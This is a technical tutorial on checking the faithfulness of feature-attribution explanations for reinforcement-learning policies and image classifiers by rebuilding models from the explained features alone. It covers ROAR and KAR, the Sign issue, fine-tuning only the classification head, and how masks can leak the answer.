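# Testing explanations by rebuilding a policy from the explained features alone

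## What the test is and what it asks

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The rule is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why it chooses a particular action. So researchers have developed methods to explain a trained policy by listing the features that determine its actions, such as certain pixels of a camera image, a few sensor readings, or concepts that people have names for. These lists can look convincing and still be wrong. One way to check a list is to build a policy that receives only the listed features and measure how much of the original policy's performance or behaviour it reproduces.

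Some notation first. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and collects a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, after which the environment moves to a new state. Often the agent receives only a partial observation, such as one camera frame, and $s$ then stands for whatever it receives. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, and Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write the expected return in the usual way as

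$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ averages over the episodes that $\pi$ produces, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. A classifier is the one-step case, in which the input is the state, the label is the action, and accuracy replaces return.

### What a list of features claims

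An attribution method scores each input by its contribution to the policy's output. A cut-off on the scores then gives a mask, which specifies which inputs to keep and which to remove. Qian and colleagues use Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a second network to produce the mask by assigning each pixel a number between 0 and 1. They trained it to keep as little of the image as possible while leaving the original policy's action on the masked image nearly unchanged. For an agent that drives in Duckietown, a simulated town for self-driving cars, the masks kept the white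 edge line and the yellow dashed line, so the explanation they give is that the agent steers by those lines.

Suppose a delivery robot drives up to a crossing and stops. It could stop because the light is red or because the car ahead brakes, and the two nearly always happen together. Most onlookers would say it stopped for the light. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a stranger case, in which a network learns to drive by copying an expert, using images that include the dashboard. The network ends up braking only when the brake indicator on the dashboard is lit, so a pedestrian alone does not make it stop. The indicator lights up because someone brakes, so the network has mistaken an effect for a cause.

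An explanation of either vehicle should be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the policy actually uses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement as evidence of faithfulness. They also argue that we should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out.

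Much of the rebuilding test's appeal is that it needs no human judge, but it relies on an assumption about how behaviour relates to reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this assumption in many existing evaluations: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is fairly safe to treat different predictions as evidence of different reasoning, because identical reasoning should give identical predictions. Inferring identical reasoning from identical predictions is much less certain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation produces the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps match the model's internal mechanisms. A rebuilt policy gives direct evidence only about outputs. The field has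 not settled on a better test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available proxies rely on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Write $\phi(s)$ for the explained features of a state, with everything else dropped. The explained features suffice for $\pi$ if some rule $g$ satisfies

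$$\pi(a \mid s) = g(a \mid \phi(s)) \quad \text{for every action } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ visits.}$$

The explained features $\phi(s)$ are sufficient if $\pi$ acts the same way in any two visited states that share them. They are necessary if the remaining features alone are not sufficient.

A feature can be sufficient to determine a policy's actions without being necessary, and it can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has two inputs, a battery reading (low or not low) and a warning lamp that lights exactly when the battery is low. Its policy reads the battery and returns the robot to the dock when the battery is low. The battery reading is sufficient because it determines the action, but it is not necessary because a rule that used only the lamp would produce the same action in every state the robot meets. Now suppose the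 lamp is replaced by a signal that shows whether the dock is free, which varies independently of the battery, and the robot returns only when the battery is low *and* the dock is free. The battery reading is now necessary because a free dock alone does not determine the action, but it is not sufficient because a low battery alone does not determine it either.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines graded versions of sufficiency and necessity for a single decision. Let $f(x)$ be a model's output on input $x$. Let $f_S(x)$ be the average output when the features in a set $S$ keep their values and the others are drawn from a reference distribution, and let $f_\emptyset$ be the average when every feature is drawn from it. The set $S$ is $\epsilon$-sufficient if $f_S(x)$ is within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. It is $\epsilon$-necessary if the average output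 is within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$ when the features in $S$ are drawn from the reference distribution and the others keep their values.

In the example of the robot with the dock signal, returning counts as 1, staying out counts as 0, and the four combinations of inputs are equally likely. When the battery is low and the dock is free, the output is 1. Keeping only the battery reading gives an average of 1/2, which differs from the true output by 1/2. Removing the battery reading also gives 1/2, which is 1/4 above the baseline $f_\emptyset$ of 1/4, so the reading falls short of full necessity by 1/4. This scale is stricter than the all-or-nothing definition because full necessity requires the model's output to return to its baseline once the features are removed.

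Because the definition covers only the states that $\pi$ visits, the warning lamp suffices for the first vacuum cleaner's policy, even though that policy never reads the lamp. An explanation can therefore name sufficient features without being faithful, since sufficiency requires only that the information in those features goes along with the actions, not that the network uses it. This can happen when there is redundancy, meaning that several features contain the same information.

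### The four steps

The test itself has the same outline wherever it appears.

1. Choose the explained features. The full observation always suffices, so a pass means little unless the list is short.
2. Withhold everything else.
3. Rebuild a policy that acts on what remains.
4. Compare it with the original policy and, ideally, with a policy rebuilt on an equally long list of random features.

Qian and colleagues point out that a trained policy is generally undefined on part of a state, and that crude masking can produce states unlike those in its training. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework that covers 26 explanation methods, requires the output to stay the same when only the withheld values change. Blurring an image fails this requirement because large shapes such as mountains remain visible. Blacking out pixels causes a different problem when black already means something. In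 the Atari game Tennis, the relevant object is black, so Shi and colleagues had to add a small value to every pixel before applying their masks.

### Four ways to rebuild

The most direct version of the test leaves the original network frozen and replaces the withheld inputs with zeros, averages or random draws. It checks whether that same network still acts the same way when the other inputs carry no information. The result can be hard to interpret because the altered inputs are unfamiliar to the network. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a standard image classifier with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in its test images with a constant. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained networks of the same design from scratch on images altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The altered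 images therefore still held plenty of usable information, and most of the frozen network's loss of accuracy came from their unfamiliarity.

More natural replacement values make the inputs less strange, but they also change what the test measures. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of drawing these values. Drawing them without regard to the kept features can produce impossible inputs, but only features that the model uses get credit. Drawing values that fit the kept features makes the inputs realistic, but a feature can then get credit just because it correlates with others that the model uses. In one example, a linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. With realistic draws, body mass index also received credit, although it was not an input to the model.

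One compromise is to train the original network a little further on inputs with random gaps before withholding features. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, leave half of each training batch whole and hide a random share of the words, from none to all, in the other half. They propose deploying the resulting model so that the test applies to the model people use. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, instead fine-tune a stand-in for the original, using masks that do not depend on the explanation. During testing, they never remove a larger share of the input than was masked in fine-tuning. Their test checks whether a model similar to the original, but trained on inputs with gaps, can still perform well without the withheld features.

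Retraining means training a new policy from reward, or a new classifier from labels, with access to the explained features only. ROAR ("remove and retrain") and its keep-and-retrain counterpart both use retraining, and *ReCCoVER* (2022) extends the idea to agents by learning a separate policy for each subset of features. The result shows whether the features hold enough information for *some* policy to do the task, but not whether the original policy used that information. Hooker and colleagues concede that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the explanation, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that after retraining one can no longer comment on the faithfulness of the deployed model.

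The remaining method is imitation, or distillation, in which a student policy receives the explained features and learns to copy the original policy's actions, good or bad. This measures how well those features predict what the original does. The student's form is often restricted too. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025), the student comes from a simpler family, such as linear policies. A poor copy may then reflect missing features or a form too rigid to use them.

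The same explanation can get different answers. Suppose someone claims that the first vacuum cleaner docks because of the warning lamp, and withholds the battery reading. The frozen policy, with its battery input stuck at "not low", never docks, so the claim fails. A retrained policy or a student can learn to dock by the lamp and match the original perfectly, in which case the claim passes. Fine-tuning could give either result, depending on whether it lasts long enough for the network to learn to use the lamp.

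### Two measures, and how they disagree

For the comparison, let $\hat\pi$ be the rebuilt policy and $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ a policy that acts at random. The scaled performance gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{rand}})}.$$

A gap of 0 means the rebuilt policy earns as much as the original, and a gap of 1 means it earns only as much as a random policy. If the original averages 200 points, the random policy 20 and the rebuilt one 182, the gap is (200 − 182)/(200 − 20), or 0.1. The formula makes sense only when the original earns more than the random policy. Some work reports the return unscaled. For example, *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) scores masks by the average return of a policy that receives only the masked states.

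Action agreement ignores reward. Over $N$ sampled states, usually ones that the original visits, it is the share in which both policies choose the same action:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(\phi(s_i)) = \pi(s_i)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the actions match and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose an agent starts in the south-west corner of a walled grid, and its goal is in the opposite corner, five squares east and five north. It has ten moves and earns 1 point if it arrives. The original policy goes east five times, then north five times. One rebuilt policy goes north until it meets the wall, then east. On the original's path, it disagrees in the first five states and agrees in the last five, so its agreement is 50%, but it always arrives, so the gap is 0. Another rebuilt policy copies the original everywhere except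 at the corner where the original turns north, where it keeps pushing east into the wall. Its agreement is 90%, but it never arrives. Since a random walker almost never arrives either, the gap is practically 1.

Networks trained to imitate drivers can also predict expert choices better but drive worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results for networks that learned to drive in the video game GTA V, with and without a record of the car's past positions. The network with the record predicted held-out expert choices better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. When driving, it covered 144.92 units of distance against 268.95 and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. One remedy is to weight disagreements by their consequences. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* bounds the difference in return between the original and the student partly by the student's disadvantage,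 which is the return lost by following the student's choices instead of the original's.

The performance gap compares how well the two policies do the task, while action agreement compares the actions they choose. *Explaining by Removing* makes the same distinction for classifiers, between loss against the true label and loss against the model's own output on the full input. Action agreement is the better measure of faithfulness, because a rebuilt policy that corrects the original's mistakes can earn a high return while describing the original poorly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an evaluation should not rely on correct labels at all, because wrong decisions need faithful explanations just as much as right ones.

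This can push the gap below zero. Shi and colleagues ran their driving agent on ten Duckietown maps with both full and masked images, and it got more reward with the masked images on nine of them. They conclude that the masks keep what is relevant to the task and filter out the rest. That may well be true of the task, but the network was frozen, so if it drove differently once some pixels were gone, it had been responding to those pixels. An explanation that lists only the road lines omits whatever was making the agent drive worse.

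## Removing or keeping input features and retraining

A frozen network can fail on altered images simply because they are unfamiliar, which is the distribution-shift argument for retraining. Hooker and colleagues add that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it as uninformative. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), trains new networks on the altered images so that the replaced pixels become familiar. ROAR became widely used for testing attribution methods, and researchers still disagree about what its surprising results mean.

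### How ROAR works

1. Train a network on the original images, then use an attribution method to score every pixel of every image in both the training and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring fraction $t$ of the pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

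If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster when the top-ranked pixels are removed than when the same number of random pixels are. Hooker and colleagues also compared each method with a Sobel filter, which ranks pixels by how sharply the image changes around them. Neither control uses the trained network, so an explanation of that network should outperform both.

They ran the test on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). They altered each dataset using 18 ways of ranking pixels and five values of $t$ from 10% to 90%, removing the top pixels in one version and keeping them in another. They trained five networks on each of the 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all.

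The simplest method they tested scores a pixel by the gradient, which is how much the network's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. Guided Backprop computes a modified gradient that drops negative signals on the way back through the layers. Integrated Gradients starts from a blank reference image $x^0$ (here a black one), moves towards the real image $x$ in $k$ small steps, and averages the gradient of the output $f$ along the way. The score of pixel $i$ is

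$$e_i = (x_i - x^0_i)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\partial f\left(x^0 + \tfrac{j}{k}(x - x^0)\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

All three methods did badly. On ImageNet, networks retrained without a random 90% of the pixels reached 63.53% accuracy. Networks retrained without the 90% that each method ranked as most important did better, reaching 66.75% for gradients, 68.20% for Integrated Gradients and 70.38% for Guided Backprop. A test without retraining would not have shown this, because a frozen network fails even when the missing pixels are random.

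Two methods that need more computation did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared scores the pixels in 15 noisy copies of an image and averages the squared scores, while VarGrad takes the variance of the scores across the copies. Applied to gradients, they lowered accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%, respectively. Plain SmoothGrad, which averages the scores without squaring them, did no better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they noticed that the two successful methods tend to remove whole objects, while the others remove pixels scattered across the image.

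### A dataset with a known answer

To check that ROAR works, Hooker and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew the informative features. Each example has a hidden number $z$, and its label is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The model sees only 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}.$$

The vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are fixed for the whole dataset, while $z$, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ are fresh draws from a standard normal distribution for each example. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features vary with $z$, while the noise $\eta$ enters all of them.

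"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests ROAR (remove and retrain) on a linear model fitted by least squares, using the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features ahead of the 4 informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed, which is when the informative ones start to go. The paper counts this as a success for ROAR.

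A smaller example shows why the two versions disagree. Take three features, $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$, $x_2 = z/5 + \eta$ and $x_3 = \eta$. By itself, $x_3$ contains no information about $z$, but a model can subtract it from $x_2$ to get $x_2 - x_3 = z/5$, which always has the same sign as $z$. If $x_3$ is set to its average of 0 and the model is left frozen, its score becomes $z/5 + \eta$, which has the right sign only about 56% of the time. A retrained model can use $x_2 - x_1 = z/10$ instead and get the sign right every time.

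The same thing happens with 16 features. Given enough data, the least-squares weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{|\mathbf{d}|^2 + 1/100}\,\mathbf{d},$$

so the 12 "uninformative" features get weights of their own, which the model uses to cancel the shared noise. The frozen model's drop in accuracy was therefore a real sign of dependence. An explanation that named only the four informative features would correctly describe where the information about $z$ is, but it would leave out 12 features that the fitted model uses. The example validates ROAR as a test of what the data contain. As a test of faithfulness to the original model, the version without retraining did better here.

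### Keeping the top pixels instead

In their appendix, Hooker and colleagues reverse ROAR with Keep And Retrain (KAR), which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest. KAR therefore tests whether the top pixels are sufficient, while ROAR tests whether they are necessary. They found KAR "a poor discriminator between estimators". The table gives their ImageNet accuracies, in per cent, for networks trained on only the highest or lowest tenth of pixels in each ranking. Keeping the lowest tenth is the same as running ROAR with 90% removed.

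| Ranking | Highest tenth kept | Lowest tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradients | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |

Keeping a random tenth of the pixels preserves 83% of the accuracy obtained with the whole image. Using a ranking to choose which pixels to keep can add at most about 13 percentage points to that, while using one to choose which to remove can lower accuracy by more than 60. Because random features can preserve so much accuracy, a policy rebuilt from the explained features needs to be compared with one rebuilt from a random list of the same length.

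The best method also differs between the columns. SmoothGrad-Squared is clearly best when its top pixels are removed, but a new network trained on only its top tenth does no better than one trained on a random tenth. The layout of the pixels may explain part of this. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, retrained networks on bird photographs after removing 90% of each image at random. Accuracy was 62% when the removed pixels were scattered and 5% when they formed a single rectangle. The scattered pixels that remain form a coarse copy of the whole picture, so a tenth of the pixels is enough if they are scattered but can be far too little otherwise.

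A small set of pixels can be enough to train an accurate image classifier. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, masked the pixels of each image step by step, beginning with those that the network's confidence depended on least. They kept the last 5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and the last 10% on ImageNet. New classifiers trained on these pixels alone lost little accuracy, although people could not recognise any part of an object in them. Some of that accuracy may come from the positions of the kept pixels, a form of leakage, but classifiers trained on random subsets of the same size did much worse on CIFAR-10.

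### Which model the result describes

ROAR does not use the original network once the mask is ready. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes better reference images for attribution methods, therefore concludes that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the *dataset*. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network too.

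Carter and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for small sets of pixels. One of their networks classified its own 5% pixel subsets of CIFAR-10 images with 94.8% accuracy. Another network of the same design, trained on the same data from different starting weights, had only 25.8% accuracy on those subsets, so the two networks evidently respond to different patterns. Yet a new network can learn from such subsets, so they would pass a retraining test as an explanation of either network.

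Song and colleagues prove that a ROAR score can improve while the explanation loses all information about the model. In their proof, the features are two independent coin tosses, and the label equals the first. One model uses the first feature, and another mistakenly uses the second. If an explanation correctly identifies the feature each model uses, removing that feature destroys the information about the label only in the first model's case. A rule that always selects the first feature, whatever the model, leads to the information being destroyed in both cases, so it gets a better ROAR score than the correct explanation.

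ROAR can also penalise a faithful explanation when the data are redundant. Suppose a film review contains both "great" and "liked", but the model uses only "great". A faithful explanation marks only "great" as important, and once that word is removed, the retrained model can still perform well by learning from "liked". *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore recomputes the scores after each round of removal and retraining, so that "liked" becomes important once "great" is gone. On a set of medical records about diabetes, only this recursive version identified gradients as faithful. However, every score after the first round explains a retrained network rather than the original.

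### Later results

Other researchers soon found the same pattern. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, removing up to 70% of the pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop did not lower accuracy after retraining. Grad-CAM did much better, and the researchers suspected that the smoothness of its maps helped. When they blurred their own method's maps, its score rose to match Grad-CAM's.

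*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) compares the two ends of a ranking using DiffROAR, the retrained accuracy on the top-ranked fraction of pixels minus the retrained accuracy on an equally large bottom-ranked fraction. A positive value means that the top-ranked pixels are more useful for classification than the bottom-ranked ones. Calculated from Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet figures, DiffROAR is 0.88 points for gradients, 2.18 for Integrated Gradients and 52.16 for SmoothGrad-Squared. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and found negative values for standard networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever they kept less than 40% of the pixels. Networks trained to resist small deliberate changes to their inputs had positive values.

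Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) checked ROAR against known answers in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, and it did poorly. They used tabular data and interpretable models, such as logistic regression, that show which features are important. On three datasets, the accuracy drop that a method caused under ROAR had correlations of −0.75, −0.63 and −0.87 with the number of truly important features the method found, so better explanations tended to get worse scores. Park and colleagues blame ROAR's all-or-nothing deletion of features, because accuracy can hold up until the last relevant feature is gone, in which case the order of the earlier ones makes no difference. They were promoting a rival test, which did much better on the same comparison.

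Papers still use ROAR despite these problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, counts ROAR and KAR among the more defensible criteria of faithfulness because they control for distribution shift. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR on CIFAR-10 to argue that its new method beats older ones. Other papers avoid ROAR because retraining takes a lot of computation. *H-Sets* (2026), for instance, uses ROAD, a variant that replaces removed features with noisy interpolated values, because it can run without retraining.

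### The Sign issue

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that ROAR itself explains why the pixels a method ranks last can be so useful to a new network. Many methods give signed scores, positive for pixels that support the predicted class and negative for pixels that count against it. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels remain until the end, and they can hold a great deal of information. Cai and colleagues call this the Sign issue.

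Their main theorem concerns a feature that two classes share but that is stronger evidence for one of them. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of each digit, and an upright stroke appears in all the ones, 80 of the sevens and no other digits. The stroke suggests a one, since only 44% of the images that contain it are sevens. In images of a one, the stroke gets a high score, so ROAR deletes it. In images of a seven, it gets a negative score because it makes the digit look like a one, so ROAR leaves it in. In the altered dataset the stroke appears only in sevens, so a new network can learn that a stroke always means seven.

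Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here the information that the stroke $S$ carries about whether the digit is a seven, $y$, rises from about 0.15 to 0.33 bits. The theorem states this in general:

$$\tilde{I}(S; y) > I(S; y),$$

where the tilde marks the altered dataset. Removing "important" features has made this feature *more* informative. The proof assumes that removal deletes the shared feature from every image of one class and leaves it in every image of the other, which real rankings will do only approximately.

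A pixel can get a negative attribution even when it raises the correct class's raw score, because a classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities that must sum to 1. If two classes have equal raw scores and a pixel adds 1 to the correct class and 2 to the other, the probability of the correct class falls from 50% to 27%, which makes the pixel's attribution negative.

Hooker and colleagues' own figures fit this account. The lowest tenth of pixels under Integrated Gradients gave 68.20%, well above a random tenth, as expected if the bottom of the ranking held informative pixels with negative scores. They also noticed that squaring the scores, which discards the sign, lifted the three basic methods slightly above random, and suggested that a negative signal may matter as much as a positive one.

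One remedy is to remove pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores, which Cai and colleagues write as |ROAR|. They prefer to keep the top pixels instead, a method they call KEAR and Hooker and colleagues call KAR, because an explainer then only has to find features that the model uses, not *every* feature that could help some model.

Defenders of keeping features and retraining must answer the objection that it barely separates explanation methods. They reply that the original comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores, and that removing features and retraining (ROAR) seemed to separate methods so well because it suits unsigned scores. The ImageNet results support this. Among the three basic methods, all signed, the best and worst differ by 3.40 points when the top 10% of features are kept and by 3.63 points when the top 90% are removed. Most of ROAR's wider spread comes from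 unsigned methods such as SmoothGrad-Squared.

The Sign issue cannot explain every negative result. Shah and colleagues ranked features by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign, and their standard networks still gave negative results. The theorem also applies to keeping features. In the digit example, KEAR keeps the stroke in the ones, where its score is high, and deletes it from the sevens, where its score is negative. The stroke then appears only in ones, so it identifies them perfectly. Cai and colleagues treat this effect as a problem only for removal, but it can raise a signed method's accuracy in either test, because what gets deleted depends on the class.

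Their results with full retraining on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (ten classes of larger photographs) illustrate this. Each figure is the percentage accuracy of networks trained on a tenth of the pixels.

| Ranking and pixels kept | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 78.62 | 63.34 | 60.19 |
| Gradients, highest | 94.38 | 72.58 | 60.42 |
| Gradients, lowest | 88.93 | 74.05 | 62.16 |
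| SmoothGrad, highest | 97.34 | 83.45 | 62.71 |
| SmoothGrad, lowest | 89.30 | 84.16 | 65.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, highest | 98.99 | 83.86 | 71.99 |
| Integrated Gradients, lowest | 97.02 | 79.54 | 60.66 |

For every signed method, keeping either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked tenth of pixels works better than keeping a random tenth, although the margin on STL10 is sometimes tiny. Integrated Gradients does best when the highest-ranked pixels are kept, but its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs. Comparing the two ends of each ranking, as Cai and colleagues recommend in their appendix, gives a more robust result. Integrated Gradients is the only method whose top tenth is more useful than its bottom tenth on all three datasets.

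### Fine-tuning only the last layer

Full retraining is slow, and it produces a network that is no longer tied to the original. Cai and colleagues address both problems with KAFT-C (keep and fine-tune, classification head). They keep the top-ranked pixels, freeze the original network's hidden layers, and train only the classification head, the final layer that turns internal features into a class. In their setup, this uses 10% of the training images and is about 100 times faster than KEAR. A second test, |RAFT-C|, removes pixels in order of the absolute value of their scores, then fine-tunes the head in the same way. If an explanation is good, accuracy should stay high under KAFT-C and fall under |RAFT-C|.

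Because the hidden layers don't change, the result depends much more on what the original network can extract from the kept pixels. High accuracy is also harder to reach. Keeping a random tenth of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images gives 63.34% accuracy with full retraining and 19.12% with KAFT-C, where guessing would give 10%. The best explainer reaches only 31.57% with KAFT-C, compared with 94.43% for the original network on whole images.

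Those low numbers probably mean that some distribution shift has returned, since the hidden layers were never trained on images with holes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an attribution counts as faithful only with respect to alterations that the model itself was trained on. KAFT-C partly meets this standard, because only its head adapts. The head also learns from the masks of the explanation under test, so it may pick up clues from them. F-Fidelity avoids training on those masks.

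Cai and colleagues tested the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer SwinT on ImageNet. They added two variants of Integrated Gradients. Expected Gradients draws its reference from a distribution, and Smoothed Integrated Gradients adds noise at each step of the path. The table shows KAFT-C accuracy in per cent with 90% of the pixels removed.

| Ranking | ResNet-50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
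| Whole image, original network | 76.13 | 81.47 |
| Random | 12.98 | 8.01 |
| Gradients | 13.06 | 7.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 18.08 | 27.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.74 | 9.92 |
| Expected Gradients | 22.10 | 19.38 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 35.61 | 42.92 |

Integrated Gradients works as its supporters hoped on ResNet-50, but on SwinT it does little better than random pixels. It also fails in |RAFT-C|, where removing the half of the pixels it scored most strongly left 47.98%, slightly more than removing a random half (45.39%). Removing half by SmoothGrad's ranking left 24.14%.

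Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The gradient may stay nearly flat along most of the path from the blank image to the real one, so that averaging adds little, or the effects of two features may cancel along the path. An example of cancellation is $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ at the point (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The two inputs are equal everywhere on the straight line between these points, so both gradients are zero and both features score 0, even though changing either input alone from 1 to 0 would raise the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise moves the path off the straight line, which would explain why the smoothed version does better.

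### Theory as a yardstick

In their small experiments, Cai and colleagues rely on theory to argue that KEAR and KAFT-C measure quality better than ROAR does. They expect Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, because it explicitly models what it means for a feature to be absent, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients, because it reduces noise. The tests that keep pixels mostly reproduce this order and ROAR violates it, which Cai and colleagues treat as signs that those tests are valid and that ROAR is distorted.

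The order reverses on SwinT, with SmoothGrad at 27.32% and Integrated Gradients at 9.92%, and this time the paper blames Integrated Gradients. This is a circular way to validate the tests, because the paper counts a clash with theory against the test when the test is ROAR, but against the explainer when the test is KAFT-C.

We can calibrate an instrument on known cases and then trust it on unknown ones, provided we know the right answers to the known cases without using the instrument. We can check a thermometer in ice water, for example, because we already know the temperature of ice water. Nobody has such independent knowledge that Integrated Gradients is the better explainer of these networks. Its theory concerns how to divide a change in one network's output among the inputs. It does not follow that a retrained network, or a retrained final layer, will learn most from the inputs with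 the highest scores.

The evidence for a fixed ranking of explanation methods is also weak. Madsen and colleagues tested text classifiers on eight datasets and found that the most faithful method depended on the task and the model, and that Integrated Gradients rarely justified using about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. Cai and colleagues' own results are mixed even on ResNet-50. Under KAFT-C, SmoothGrad does worse than plain gradients until 60% of the pixels have been removed. Under |RAFT-C|, SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients at every level of removal except 90%.

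Parts of their case do not depend on assuming which explainer is best. The argument about negative scores rests on how ROAR deletes pixels. The comparison between the two ends of a ranking does not need that assumption either, and Integrated Gradients did well on it in the small experiments. The cancellation example is simple arithmetic, although cancellation is only a guess at what went wrong on SwinT.

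Shah and colleagues built a dataset that provides an independent check on explanations. Each image had two blocks, one containing a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other a meaningless square pattern, with the digit placed at the top or the bottom at random. Their networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of the predictions, so the networks must have been using the digit. Gradients nonetheless highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, they highlighted only the digit, which suggests that gradients mark every place where a digit *could* be. On data like these, an explainer that highlights the pattern is wrong, however strong its theoretical basis, and so is a test that rewards it. Cai and colleagues did not try KEAR or KAFT-C on data of this kind.

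## How the choice of features can give away the answer

Most explainers choose different features in different states. They make that choice after processing the whole state, so the mask, which marks the kept features, can itself carry information about the state and the action. A policy that trains on masked states may then learn to predict the action from the mask and ignore the values of the kept features. This leakage can distort any rebuilding test in which a model trains on the explanation's masks.

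Suppose an agent sees a maze from above and can move north, east, south or west. The four corner pixels of its view are always black. An explanation picks the top-left pixel whenever the policy goes north, the top-right for east, the bottom-right for south and the bottom-left for west. To test the explanation, someone keeps the picked pixel, paints everything else grey, and trains a student to copy the policy. The student's input is now one black pixel whose position gives the action, so the student reaches 100% agreement with the policy even though the four corner pixels never change in the original view.

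Choosing $k$ features out of $d$ can convey up to $\log_2 \binom{d}{k}$ bits. Choosing one corner out of four can convey 2 bits, just enough to identify one of four actions. Choosing one pixel out of the 784 in a small image can convey 9.6 bits, while identifying a digit from 0 to 9 takes only 3.3. If the chosen features are the same in every state, the choice conveys nothing, however many features there are.

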